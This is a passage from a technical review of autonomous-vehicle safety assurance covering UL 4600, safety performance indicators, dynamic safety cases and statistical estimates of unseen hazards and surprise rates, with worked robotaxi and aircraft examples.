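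If the company breaks its promise, that benefit disappears, and people on the road suffer the consequences. Koopman and Wagner try to prevent this by saying that a company may not lower its initial standards on the ground that updates will fix the problems later, or wait for several fatal crashes before acting. It should learn from near misses, which are usually much more common than crashes. This is sensible, but some hazards may give no recognisable near miss before the first injury. The fourth question is also the hardest to answer from documents. UL highly recommends that companies measure their safety culture, but a company may behave differently under commercial pressure than it did when the assessor visited.

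### Safety in an open world

Koopman has since criticised the definitions his own standard uses. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object to the industry's habit of identifying hazards, reducing the risk from each to a reasonable level and then calling the vehicle safe. They think this fails in an open world, where a vehicle may keep meeting individually rare hazards that nobody has identified. They exempt UL 4600 from part of this criticism because it allows for considerable uncertainty at release and requires feedback from the field. But the standard's definition of a safety case still refers to "a given application in a given environment".

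That phrase was less of a problem when a human driver could notice that conditions had changed and stop. An automated car has to detect on its own that it has left its intended environment, and it may lack the concepts to do so. Koopman and Widen give the example of yellow tape at an emergency scene, which a car might classify as flimsy plastic that it can safely drive through.

They also describe harm that doesn't come from a vehicle moving dangerously. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency work. In many such cases a car had stopped because it couldn't proceed safely, which protected it from a crash but blocked a fire engine. One mass stranding was attributed to a concert that overloaded the mobile phone network, although the concert was not on the street where the cars stopped.

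Looking only at total risk can also obscure who bears it. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, 20 of them pedestrians, and automated cars cut the total to 50 but raise pedestrian deaths to 40. Many people would reject the change even though total deaths fell, and pedestrians would have good reason to.

Koopman and Widen therefore propose to define acceptable safety as satisfying a set of *safety constraints*, which are limits that stakeholders place on risk or other aspects of the system. Acceptable total risk would usually be one of several constraints.

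| Term | UL 4600 | Koopman and Widen's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Sufficient to achieve the overall risk set in the safety case | Meets all safety constraints, as the safety case shows |
| Risk | Probability and severity of a loss event | Probability of a loss *or pattern of losses*, and how much its consequences matter to stakeholders |
| Loss | Substantial harm to people, animals, property or the environment | Any adverse outcome, including damage to the system itself and wider costs to society |
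| Safety case | Argument that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment | Argument that safety engineering has ensured that the system meets a comprehensive set of constraints, with no restriction to a given environment |

They also define safety engineering as lasting for the whole life of the product and including feedback from the field. By that definition, a company that stopped looking for new hazards at release would no longer be doing safety engineering.

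In the snow example, twenty cars blocking the road to a hospital would count as a pattern of losses even if none of them hit anything. The company might also adopt a constraint that Koopman and Widen suggest, such as requiring cars to leave the travel lanes when a fire engine approaches with its siren on, whatever collision risk the software estimates.

Constraints have an advantage against unlisted hazards. A rule against blocking fire engines applies whether the car stopped because of snow, a concert or something nobody has imagined, and people can see a breach without knowing its cause. There are probably far fewer kinds of outcome to forbid than there are possible causes. But someone still has to think of each constraint, and the companies that first sent robotaxis into San Francisco could have failed to think of the one about fire engines. Koopman and Widen accept that some requirements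 will be unknown at release, such as those arising from future court decisions.

Koopman and Widen argue against keeping the old definitions and interpreting them more broadly, because companies seeking the cheapest route to conformity will choose the narrowest interpretation they can defend. Their proposal has found some support outside the car industry. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) applies the idea of managing risk through constraints to any complex system. Koopman and Widen's proposal came too late for the 2023 edition of UL 4600.

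### Long lists and no pass mark

Koopman reports a common complaint that the standard's length creates a lot of extra work for companies. The first edition ran to 281 pages and the third to 291. He replies in Mobility Engineering that developers only have to deal with what matters for their vehicle, and that the lists are meant to keep them from missing it. His reply is fair about the engineering but understates the paperwork. A company still has to read each prompt, decide whether it matters and, if it excludes something relevant, argue that the exclusion is safe. This may be expensive for a small company, though discovering the same hazards on the road would probably cost more.

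Another worry is that a standard written this early will lock in outdated technology. Koopman answers that UL 4600 prescribes no technology and lets teams leave out topics that don't apply to them. The prompts could still become outdated if new designs fail in new ways, so this answer depends on UL keeping them up to date.

The lack of a pass mark is more serious. The developer's own safety case defines what "safe" means, so two companies could both conform to UL 4600 while accepting very different levels of risk. UL treats the acceptable level as a question of law, policy and ethics, outside its remit. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving division, had earlier worked on the US government's five-star crash ratings. He too resisted the appeal of a stamp of approval, and saw a safety case as a continuing process. His view is reasonable for unlisted hazards, because a pass mark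 would be one more rating based on the evidence available at release. A regulator could still set a maximum tolerable risk and use the safety case to judge whether a company is likely to stay below it.

The secrecy that UL 4600 permits is harder to defend. An assessment report describes how far a company has conformed to the standard but leaves out the contents of the safety case, and the company doesn't even have to publish whether it conforms. This protects trade secrets, but it also excludes the people most likely to notice a missed hazard. For example, residents who use chairs to hold their parking spaces can't read the safety case and point out that it omits them.

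## Safety performance indicators: how they detect a broken claim

The *safety performance indicators* (SPIs) that UL 4600 requires are meant to expose false claims in a safety case. The standard originally defined an SPI loosely as a performance metric specifically related to safety. Koopman and Kane noticed that people tended to use the name for figures that had little to do with safety, so they tightened the definition in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*. In their version, an SPI belongs to a safety case and is "a metric supported by evidence that uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim". Ratiu and colleagues quote the same wording from the 2023 edition of the standard.

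A *metric* is a number that describes the car, such as incidents per million kilometres, or the people who build and maintain it, such as maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs. *Supported by evidence* means that the number is measured, so a failure rate that an engineer has only calculated doesn't qualify. The *threshold* is the limit of what is tolerable. The safety case must state it, because the same number can be acceptable in one car and not in another. A camera that misses 1% of pedestrians may be good enough in a car whose other sensors detect them, but far too poor in a car without those sensors. To *condition a claim* is to make its truth depend on comparing the metric with the threshold. If the measurement falls on the wrong side of the threshold, which engineers call a violation, the claim is false.

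Most performance figures are not SPIs. Smooth cornering makes passengers comfortable and might go along with fewer crashes, but a measure of it is an SPI only if the safety case contains a claim about it and a threshold. An SPI also differs from an on-board safety monitor, which checks one car and can make it stop. Some SPI violations do call for stopping the car, but others are visible only in the records of the whole fleet, and no single car could have done anything about them.

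Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of Edge Case Research, say SPIs should be used to check three things: whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether the field data look as expected. The last check is the least specific and perhaps the most useful against unlisted hazards. If the cars in a fleet report a third fewer pedestrians per kilometre in November than in October, somebody should investigate. People may be staying indoors, or the cars may be failing to detect some pedestrians.

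### What chapter 16 requires

Chapter 16 of the standard covers these indicators. As Ratiu and colleagues summarise, its clauses address how companies define SPIs, collect violations and the underlying data, use them to improve the product, and use other data to check how well the SPIs predict trouble. Elsewhere the standard requires companies to record which product configuration each measurement came from, which helps to separate an old software version's results from those of the current version.

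The chapter distinguishes *lagging indicators*, which count harm that has happened, from *leading indicators*, which give warning before harm occurs. A note in chapter 16 states that relying on lagging indicators alone is not acceptable. The table shows how a company might follow this rule for the three sub-claims about the imaginary robotaxi introduced earlier, using invented thresholds.

| Claim | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator |
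|---|---|---|
| The car detects people in the road early enough to stop for them | The camera misses a person whom the laser sensor detects: at most once in 1,000 encounters | Collisions with people: at most 1 in 100 million km |
| If a sensor or computer fails, the car comes to a safe stop | Fail-safes that activate unexpectedly: at most 1 in 100,000 km | Collisions during or just after such a stop: at most 1 in 100 million km |
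| If conditions leave the operational design domain, the car notices and pulls over | Time between the start of heavy fog, according to a weather station, and the car's reaction: at most 2 minutes | Collisions outside the domain: at most 1 in 100 million km |

### Watching a claim instead of a hazard

Suppose the robotaxi's builders did not consider yellow raincoats. On the first wet morning after release, the camera software mistakes several people in yellow raincoats for road signs. Each time, the laser sensor detects a solid, human-sized object and the car brakes. Nobody is hurt, but within a few days the first leading indicator in the table crosses its threshold. The indicator doesn't identify the cause, so engineers find it by reviewing the recordings and seeing what the missed people were wearing.

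The indicator could do this because it monitors a claim. Low sun, a smear on the lens or a costume parade would have raised the same count. The engineers had to state what the camera should achieve and find a way to notice when it didn't, but they never had to list the reasons it might fail. A test checks only the conditions that somebody put into it. The ability to detect failures whose causes nobody listed is the main advantage of an SPI over a rating. It is also why UL ties SPIs to the safety case, because an indicator tied to a list of hazards could detect only the hazards already on the list.

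The method depends heavily on noticing the failure. If the laser sensor had missed the people too, the count would have stayed at zero until a collision. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a prototype car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Safety engineers want to know how often the car misses a pedestrian, but the car can't measure this directly while driving. Specialists may therefore propose substitutes, such as estimates of how uncertain the perception software is, or conditions known to affect it, including weather, time of day and speed. Uncertainty estimates could fail in the raincoat case, because a network that has firmly learned that yellow means road sign may report very little uncertainty while it makes the mistake.

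An SPI also has to be tied to a claim, so it can't help with a requirement that nobody has thought of. Not blocking fire engines was once such a requirement.

### Reading a count of rare events

A violated SPI shows that its claim is false, but a satisfied SPI doesn't prove the claim true, because, as Ratiu and colleagues explain, an SPI detects only some of the ways a claim can fail. For example, the braking indicator may be well within its limit while the car has a fault that appears only on cobblestones. When events are rare, statistics also limit what can be concluded from either a violated or a satisfied SPI.

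Take a claim that a certain type of incident happens no more than once in 100 million km, a budget that Koopman and Kane use as an illustration. The fleet has driven 50 million km. If the true rate is exactly the budgeted one and incidents are independent, the expected number so far is 0.5, and the chance of seeing none is

e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%.

So a fleet that meets its budget still has a 39% chance of at least one incident by now. The chance of three or more is

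1 − e^(−0.5) · (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 1.4%.

The table compares this fleet with a more dangerous one that has five times the budgeted rate.

| Incidents in 50 million km | Chance if the rate is 1 per 100 million km | Chance if the rate is 5 per 100 million km | What the operator should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 8% | The claim has survived so far, but the record is too short to confirm it |
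| At least one | 39% | 92% | With exactly one, investigate it; the rate alone doesn't refute the claim |
| At least two | 9% | 71% | With exactly two, suspect the claim and consider restricting operation while engineers look for a common cause |
| At least three | 1.4% | 46% | Treat the claim as false |

A clean record is weak evidence, as it was for the shuttle's 112 flights. If the true incident rate were six times the budget, the fleet would have had a 5% chance of driving 50 million km without an incident. A fleet exactly on budget would have to drive about 300 million km before its chance of having no incidents fell to 5%.

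A threshold of three also has a drawback: the fleet with five times the budgeted rate would stay below it more often than not. A threshold of one would catch most of the dangerous fleets, but it would also flag 39% of the fleets that are exactly on budget. A company also watches many claims at once. If it had 200 independent SPIs of this kind, all exactly on budget, each would have a 1.4% chance of reaching the threshold of three, so about three would do so by chance. "A violation falsifies the claim" is therefore a rule for action. An operator needs such a rule because it would otherwise be too easy to dismiss any particular violation as bad luck.

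One incident can still refute a different claim. If the recording shows that the car drove towards an adult in plain view for four seconds without detecting him, a claim that it detects adults in plain view within one second is false, however many miles the fleet has driven. The operator shouldn't dismiss the crash because the budget allowed for one.

Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, use a much more sensitive trigger in their work at NASA's Ames Research Center. If the safety case gives an event probability p per mission, then over k missions the threshold is

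t = k · p,

which is simply the expected number. When the count exceeds t, rounded to a whole number, they re-estimate the probability and recalculate the risk. For an event expected 10 times, a system that is exactly as good as claimed will exceed the threshold about 42% of the time. This would be a terrible rule for grounding a fleet, but it is a reasonable one for redoing a calculation.

Leading indicators help mainly because they count events that are more frequent than crashes. Suppose the safety case also allows one near miss per million km, so the fleet should have about 50 in 50 million km. If its true rates of near misses and crashes are both double what the safety case allows, it will have about 100 near misses, which chance could hardly explain. The same fleet would have only an 8% chance of three or more crashes. But near misses are a good guide only if they share causes with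 crashes, and a company can't check that until it has some crashes to compare them with.

### From a violation to a response

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, a 2015 paper by Denney, Pai and Ibrahim Habli, gave an early account of what should happen once an SPI has crossed its threshold, with an example from aviation. A *dynamic safety case* is one that its owners keep revising from operational data for as long as the product is in use.

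Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* describes four repeating activities. Engineers *identify* the weak points of the argument and tie each to something measurable. They *monitor* those quantities, *analyse* whether the associated claims still deserve confidence, and *respond*. Some responses can follow rules written in advance. In one example, part of an argument assumes that traffic stays below a certain density, and if traffic reaches that density, software removes that part. This helps expose a gap in the argument, but only people can decide what should fill it. In another example, falling confidence in a claim creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence.

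This was a change of attitude as well as method. Denney and colleagues described a traditional view in which an argument that needs updating after the product enters service was invalid to begin with. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney said a safety case should be "an active document you use to govern your activities". In his *SEAMS Keynote talk* (2022), Koopman said carmakers had their own version of the older view, a "useful fiction" that a vehicle was safe for its whole life once released. As a result, he said, evidence of a defect too often led to denial, because admitting it meant blame and an expensive recall. He wanted responding to field reports to become an ordinary daily task.

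Before anyone can respond sensibly, engineers have to find the root cause. Fratrik and Nneji point out that it may lie in the testing, the operation, the procedures or the training data. Ratiu and colleagues then describe three broad responses, which in the raincoat case might look like this:

- **Restrict operation.** The company keeps its cars off the road when it rains. In milder cases it could lower their speed or close certain streets to them, and in extreme ones it would ground the fleet.
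- **Change the product.** Engineers add pictures of people in yellow to the training data and retrain the network.
- **Change the safety case.** They correct the claim about detecting people, add the evidence that was missing, and attach a new indicator if the old ones reacted too late.

The order depends on how dangerous the fault is and how large the fleet is. If a fault injures someone every 3 million km, and 1,000 cars each drive 300 km a day, the company has ten days on average before the next injury. With 10,000 cars, it has one day. Retraining and testing a network would probably take longer than either, so the restriction has to come first.

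Changing the safety case takes the least effort and is the easiest response to abuse, since an operator can clear almost any violation by raising the threshold. This is sometimes legitimate, because the original limit was stricter than safety required. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) examines an unjustified form called *practical drift*, in which an operator relaxes one safety margin to improve service, sees no harm, relaxes another, and ends up with far more risk than anyone approved. Denney and Pai compare this to keeping up with speeding traffic, which often goes well but is still more dangerous.

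Their worked example, with illustrative figures, is an aircraft that taxis by camera along a wet runway at dusk. When a neural network can no longer be relied on to follow the centreline, a safeguard should disengage it. In 32 tests before release the safeguard failed 8 times, which gives an estimated success rate of 24/32, or 75%. The operator later lets the aircraft stray further before disengaging the network, so as to free the runway sooner. In the next 10 taxi runs there are 4 failures by the original standard, where the threshold was 2. Adding the new results to the old ones gives

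(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71%.

Denney and Pai also revise their estimate of how often something obscures the runway markings. This raises the calculated probability of running off the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. They suggest that the change may be acceptable because the aircraft stays in the same risk category. When the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability rises to 24 in 100,000, which is fifteen times the original figure and above the approved limit. This could happen before any aircraft has run off the side.

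An SPI violation shows that a claim is false, and the risk model adds an estimate of how much that matters. But the 71% is probably too high for the relaxed safeguard, because the 32 tests took place before the operator changed it. The 10 later runs alone give 60%, although 10 runs are very few.

The rule for how a loss of confidence in one claim affects the claims above it also matters. Denney and colleagues colour each claim green, orange or red according to current confidence in it. Under their strict rule, a claim turns red if any of its sub-claims is red. Under a permissive alternative, it turns red only if none of the other sub-claims is green. The permissive rule suits an argument whose branches can substitute for one another. It would be dangerous for the imaginary robotaxi, because the top claim might not turn red while the car was failing to detect people, as long as the car still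 stopped safely when a computer broke down.

### Checking the indicators themselves

A company that relies on SPIs is making an argument that can itself be wrong. Ratiu and colleagues, who work at Volkswagen, its software company CARIAD and the University of Stuttgart, wrote out this argument in 2024 and then challenged it. The argument holds only if the company has defined enough of the right SPIs, collects and analyses violations in time, and responds adequately. If any of these conditions fails, the safety case can become invalid without the company finding out or doing enough about it.

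They raise eleven challenges to the three legs. The deepest, already mentioned, is that there may be no sufficient set of SPIs in an open world. A related, more practical challenge is that real safety cases are so large that engineers can attach indicators to only some of the claims. Timing is nearly as serious a problem, since even a good leading indicator may give its warning too late for people to react, or none at all if the fault injures the first person who encounters it.

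Ratiu and colleagues don't refute these challenges but propose eight *meta-SPIs*, indicators that measure whether the ordinary SPIs are working. The most important detects harm that occurred although no SPI lower in the safety case was in violation. If the robotaxi hits someone in yellow while the detection indicators are all satisfied, the company has to retrain the network, find out why its indicators missed the problem, and add better ones.

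Several other meta-SPIs concern the organisation. One detects that an SPI has been violated again before engineers have finished analysing the previous violation, which means the team is falling behind and the company needs an immediate stopgap. Others detect that engineers can't find a cause, or that violations continue after a supposed fix. If violations continue even after the company has restricted operation, it has to tighten the restriction, up to grounding the fleet.

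Denney and colleagues derive a similar test from the calculation of risk. Suppose accidents are becoming more common, although their listed causes are no more frequent than expected and the safeguards work as well as expected. Under this test, the design is "incomplete" or, if the accident rate exceeds the approved limit, unsafe enough to stop operation. Something missing from the model must be contributing to the accidents, such as an unlisted cause or two safeguards that fail together. This is the closest the method comes to detecting an unknown unknown.

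Using a loss that came without warning as a sign of inadequate indicators has two difficulties. It is a lagging indicator, because it comes only after the harm, and UL forbids companies to rely on lagging indicators alone. Also, no car is free of risk, so if a safety case allows one crash in 100 million km, a crash should be expected sometimes even when every other indicator is in order. A single loss without warning should prompt an investigation of the indicators, but only a pattern of such losses, or a clear gap in one case, shows that the indicators are inadequate.

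Habli would probably ask the investigators to check again whether the loss really came without warning. He writes that in almost all theories of safety, accidents are "rarely total surprises" because the information existed but was hard to find, complicated to analyse or low on somebody's list of priorities. A remote operator may have mentioned the yellow raincoats in a shift report that no SPI covered. Habli also says that a safety case usually includes a claim that the list of hazards is sufficient. A company can attach an indicator to that claim too, by counting surprises of every kind.

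### Indicators on board

All of this takes hours at best, but a car that meets something strange needs to react in seconds. In *DRSPI*, Diaz and Woon (2022) therefore propose computing SPIs in the car while it drives. They attach the indicators to detailed claims low in the safety case, where a violation should appear before any harm does. The car treats a violation as a sign that it is in a situation nobody tested, and applies a remedy that engineers assigned to that indicator in advance. For example, if the camera and the laser sensor have disagreed unusually often in the last minute, the car might slow down until they agree again.

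Denney and colleagues demonstrate a similar approach with the taxiing aircraft. Engineers trained its network in clear and overcast weather on runways with a centreline, but the aircraft reaches an intersection where the line is missing. Onboard software flags the unusual input, forecasts the probability of exceeding the allowed offset, and selects a contingency action.

A single car can't check a claim about one incident in 100 million km, so runtime indicators can replace only some of those computed for the fleet. They also fail when the perception software assigns high confidence to a wrong result. The planned response may itself be dangerous, as when many cars stop in the same snowstorm. Koopman argued in 2022 that the need to protect lives would limit how far anyone could rely on a car adapting by itself, and that engineers' feedback should work alongside such adaptation. This division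 of labour seems right, because the car can become more cautious within a second but engineers still have to find out why it needed to.

Runtime and fleet indicators both depend on data that the car's software makes available, and getting that data depends partly on how the developers organise their work. Schubert and colleagues worked on a German research project with four prototype vehicles, where it was often unclear who needed what information about performance indicators. Their process assigns coordination to a dedicated person or group. Safety engineers work down from what the car must achieve to the measurements they need, while specialists in each function work up from its known ways of failing. System architects help turn the results into interfaces through which each component reports its data.

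The bottom-up half will mostly find failures that somebody already knows about. The choice of indicators still affects how a company can deal with unforeseen hazards later, because nobody can recover a signal after a crash if the car never recorded it. Schubert and colleagues assume that companies such as Waymo and Zoox follow some defined process for choosing their indicators, but know of none that is public.

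### Does it prevent harm?

There is very little evidence on whether safety performance indicators (SPIs) reduce harm. Koopman and Kane argue from the definition of an SPI. Denney and Pai use illustrative numbers and have a preliminary implementation in their software tool, AdvoCATE. Ratiu and colleagues leave the validation of meta-SPIs to future work. None of them reports a trial or an operator's data showing that a fleet with SPIs hurt fewer people than it would have without them. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) write that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce", and they try to fill the gap with robots that work beside people in factories.

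Safety cases in general have a similar problem. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who have spent years developing the method, acknowledge in *Safety Cases* that its proponents have justified it by theory and by plausible, common-sense arguments.

Construction offers some indirect support. The National Academies' *Airport Incident Reporting Practices* (2019) cites a survey in which a builders' association found that leading indicators had a positive effect among its member companies. But companies that track leading indicators may also be better run in other ways, and a building site is very different from a learned driving system.

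Robotaxi operators may already have the data for a better test. An operator could publish each SPI and its threshold before a period of driving begins, then afterwards publish every violation and crash with its date. Outsiders could then count how many crashes followed a violation of a relevant indicator, how many came without warning, and how often a violation led to a change that stopped the problem from recurring. This would show whether the warnings come before the harm, but it would not prove that SPIs had saved anyone, since there would be no comparable fleet without them.

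## Surprise rates: estimating the hazards not yet seen

Safety performance indicators can expose a hazard that nobody listed, but only once the product is on the road. A regulator would like to know how many such hazards remain before the product carries passengers. Test driving records may help to estimate this, because if engineers have met something unexpected every day for six months, they will probably do so again tomorrow.

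*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (Koopman, 2020) proposes that a company count the surprises it encounters during testing and use the *surprise arrival rate* to forecast how often they will occur soon after release. This makes the rate the best candidate for a pre-release measure of unlisted hazards.

The idea comes from *software reliability growth models*, which programmers have used for more than forty years to decide when to stop testing. Suppose a team tests a program each week and fixes the bugs it finds, and that it finds 40 bugs in the first week, then 20, 10 and 5. If the number keeps halving, the team will find 2.5, 1.25 and so on in later weeks, for a total of 5 more. It can then decide whether finding them is worth the delay. Halving is the simplest curve, and researchers have proposed many others, each with its own assumptions.

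Koopman counts surprises instead of bugs. A surprise means that either something is missing from the description of the operational design domain, or the car has left that domain in a way nobody designed it to detect. He distinguishes surprises from *disengagements*, when a safety driver takes over or the system gives up control. If test drivers take over 400 times in a month, and engineers find that 310 of these were precautions, 60 came from ordinary bugs and 30 were surprises, only the 30 belong in the count. Some surprises involve no disengagement, as when the camera misses a person in yellow but the car brakes because the laser sensor detects them. Engineers therefore have to investigate near misses and odd behaviour that did no harm.

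The metric works only if people look for surprises. A company that halves the number of staff reviewing recordings will probably log fewer surprises, and its car will appear to have matured. An assessor could estimate how many surprises reviewers miss by planting 50 unusual events in the recordings. If the reviewers find 40 of them, the true surprise rate is probably about 25% higher than the recorded one, or more if the planted events were easier to spot than real ones.

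A car that seems mature in testing can still produce frequent surprises across a large fleet. If one car produces a surprise every 10,000 hours, 1,000 such cars working ten hours a day would together produce one every day. Koopman accepts that the rate will probably never reach zero. He wants it to be acceptably low, with evidence that the car usually recognises that something has gone wrong and responds safely.

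### The chance that the next surprise is new

A surprise rate mixes new hazards with repeats of old ones. To separate them, one can use a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma codes. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a species they haven't recorded. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to software testing, with kinds of program behaviour in place of species.

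Suppose a test fleet has had 50 surprises in 200,000 km. Engineers sort them by type and find that 20 types occurred exactly once. The estimate then takes four steps:

1. Pick one of the 50 surprises at random and pretend that it hasn't happened yet.
2. Check whether its type appears among the other 49. It is missing from them only if that type occurred once.
3. This is true of 20 of the 50 surprises, so the chance of picking one is 20/50, or 40%.
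4. The next real surprise stands in almost the same relation to the 50 as the one picked did to the other 49. Its chance of being a new type is therefore also about 40%.

In general, if n is the number of surprises and N₁ the number of types seen once,

chance that the next surprise is new ≈ N₁ / n.

This also follows from the algebra. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of all surprises, the expected value of N₁ is the sum over all types of n · pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is the chance that a surprise has a type absent from n − 1 others. Calculating N₁/n doesn't require knowing the shares or the number of types.

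The fleet has one surprise every 4,000 km, and an estimated 40% of surprises are of a new type, so it meets a new type about once every 10,000 km. At that rate, a commercial fleet driving 200,000 km a day would at first meet about 20 new types a day. The 40% estimate is rough. Böhme cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/n, which for 50 surprises means a typical error of up to 14 percentage points, so the commercial fleet might meet from 13 to 27 new types a day.

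The number of unseen types is harder to estimate than how often they turn up. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives an approximate lower bound of N₁²/(2N₂), where N₂ is the number of types seen twice. If 5 types occurred twice, the formula gives a lower bound of about 40 unseen types. There could be far more, because very rare types are unlikely to appear in the sample.

These estimates depend on how engineers sort the surprises into types. If they decide that ten of the one-off types are five types seen twice each, N₁ falls from 20 to 10 and the chance of a new type falls to 20%. A person in a yellow raincoat and a road worker in a yellow vest might reasonably count as one type or two. A company that wants to release its car has a motive to merge types, so it should set the sorting rules before testing begins.

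The sample must also resemble the driving to come. Böhme assumes that the chance of meeting each type stays roughly constant, and that the search can reach those types. He compares the search to a net, which doesn't catch species smaller than its mesh. Test cars that never drive at night can't provide an estimate of night-time hazards, and if the recordings leave out what happens under the car, the count may never include a person trapped there.

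Böhme tried the method on six programs, using software that generates test inputs automatically, for a total of 8.2 months of computing. The estimates were reasonably accurate, though not always. For one image-handling program, the method forecast after ten minutes that the tests would cover 71.7% of the program's statements by fifteen minutes. They covered 83.3%, because the testing software changes its search based on what it finds. A test fleet's search also changes when engineers send cars back to districts where they had trouble. Ecologists usually advise against forecasting beyond twice the size of the sample. In the earlier fleet example, that limit would allow a forecast for only the first day of commercial driving.

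*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the same estimate for tests that have found no errors. Engineers sort all inputs into types, including the harmless ones. If no error has occurred, the first one would be a new type, so it can't be more likely than meeting a new type. On the road, this argument again depends on the categories. If "pedestrian crossing in the rain" is already on the list, a pedestrian in yellow crossing in the rain won't count as new, although the car may fail to detect them.

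### Two worlds with the same risk

A falling surprise rate is good news only if each discovery removes a substantial share of the risk. In a hypothetical *short-list world*, a car faces 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per million km. In a *long-list world*, it faces 100,000 types, each occurring once per billion km. The car starts out equally dangerous in both worlds, with one surprise every 10,000 km.

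Suppose engineers fix every type of hazard perfectly the first time they see it, and all types are equally harmful. If a type occurs at rate r per km, the chance that the fleet has not encountered it after d km is e^(−rd), which is also the share of the original risk that remains.

| Distance driven | Short list: types fixed | Short list: risk left | Long list: types fixed | Long list: risk left |
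|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 km | 10 | 90% | 10 | 99.99% |
| 1 million km | 63 | 37% | 100 | 99.9% |
| 10 million km | 100 | less than 0.01% | 995 | 99% |
| 1 billion km | 100 | none | 63,000 | 37% |

After 100,000 km, the engineers in each world have fixed about ten hazards and can't tell which world they are in. After 10 million km, those in the long-list world have fixed almost a thousand, but their car is nearly as dangerous as when they began.

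The long-list world is an extreme case of a heavy tail. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman argues that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. The problem at least shows up in the surprise rate, which barely falls in the long-list world. It can show up in N₁/n even before engineers have fixed anything. After a million km without fixes, each fleet would have had about 100 surprises. About 37 of these would be of types seen once in the short-list world, compared with almost all of them in the long-list world. But if engineers fix each type immediately and then stop logging it, every recorded surprise will be of a type seen once, and N₁/n will be 100% in both worlds. To tell the two worlds apart this way, they need to keep counting each type of situation after the car has learned to handle it.

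The second world is pessimistic partly because each fix removes only one type. Suppose instead that the 100,000 types fall into 1,000 families of 100, and that one example is enough to fix a whole family. Each family then turns up on average once in 10 million km, and after that distance 37% of the risk is left instead of 99%. Teaching a network to recognise people in all kinds of unusual clothing therefore reduces risk much more than teaching it to recognise people in yellow raincoats. Koopman also expects some benefit from such generalisation, but he adds that cars will need to detect unfamiliar situations and stay safe in them.

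Learning a whole family from one example is difficult, however. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain that a network learns by using data to adjust its parameters, and ordinary driving data contain almost no information about rare dangers. If only one scene in a million is informative, then under their assumptions the training signal has at least a million times the variance it would have if engineers could filter out the other scenes. Filtering is hard because someone has to decide which scenes matter. Liu and Feng note that crashes alone are not enough, since the network also has to learn from near misses that it handled correctly.

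### Proof by mileage

Companies could ignore types altogether and count only harm. The standard shortcut for a record without harm is the *rule of three*. The chance of a clean record, e^(−rd), falls to 5% when rd is about 3, so to claim with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below r, one needs about

d = 3 / r

miles without harm.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied essentially this calculation to self-driving cars. It used a human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

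Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting a ceiling on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Putting a ceiling on the injury rate is more practical. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, about 4 million miles without an injury would show with 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is below the human one.

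In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called Kalra and Paddock's 400-year estimate "silly" and asked why anyone would use only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a company could show that its car was safe *before* mass operation. Jones's 100,000 cars would already be in mass operation, so the public would be exposed to any danger while the evidence was being collected.

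In 1993 Strigini and Bev Littlewood had made the underlying point about airliners, that test flights add almost nothing to the manufacturer's existing confidence. Strigini thinks Kalra and Paddock's calculation is still useful, although it assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change. If a company's evidence is too weak under that favourable assumption, it is certainly too weak in practice.

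### Confidence from early operation

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask only how likely the fleet is to get through its next stretch of driving without a mishap. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) had suggested that regulators could view the certification of airliners in the same way. About 1,000 test flights can't justify confidence in the tens of millions of flights a successful type will make, but they may justify confidence in a small fleet's first six months. Safe operation during those months then supports confidence in the next six.

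Suppose engineers are 82% sure that their car has no fault that would ever cause a mishap, and the fleet has driven for a year without one. They want to know the risk of a mishap over the same distance again. It depends on how dangerous the car is if it does have a fault, which nobody knows, so Bishop and colleagues look for the worst case. A very dangerous car would almost certainly have had a mishap in the first year. A car with a very slight fault would probably get through the second year as well. The worst case is in between, where the faulty car has about a 47.5% chance of getting through each year:

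- The chance of a clean first year is 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.475 ≈ 0.906.
- After a clean year, the chance that the car is faulty has fallen from 18% to 0.0855 / 0.906 ≈ 9.4%.
- The chance of a mishap in the second year is therefore 9.4% × 52.5% ≈ 5%.

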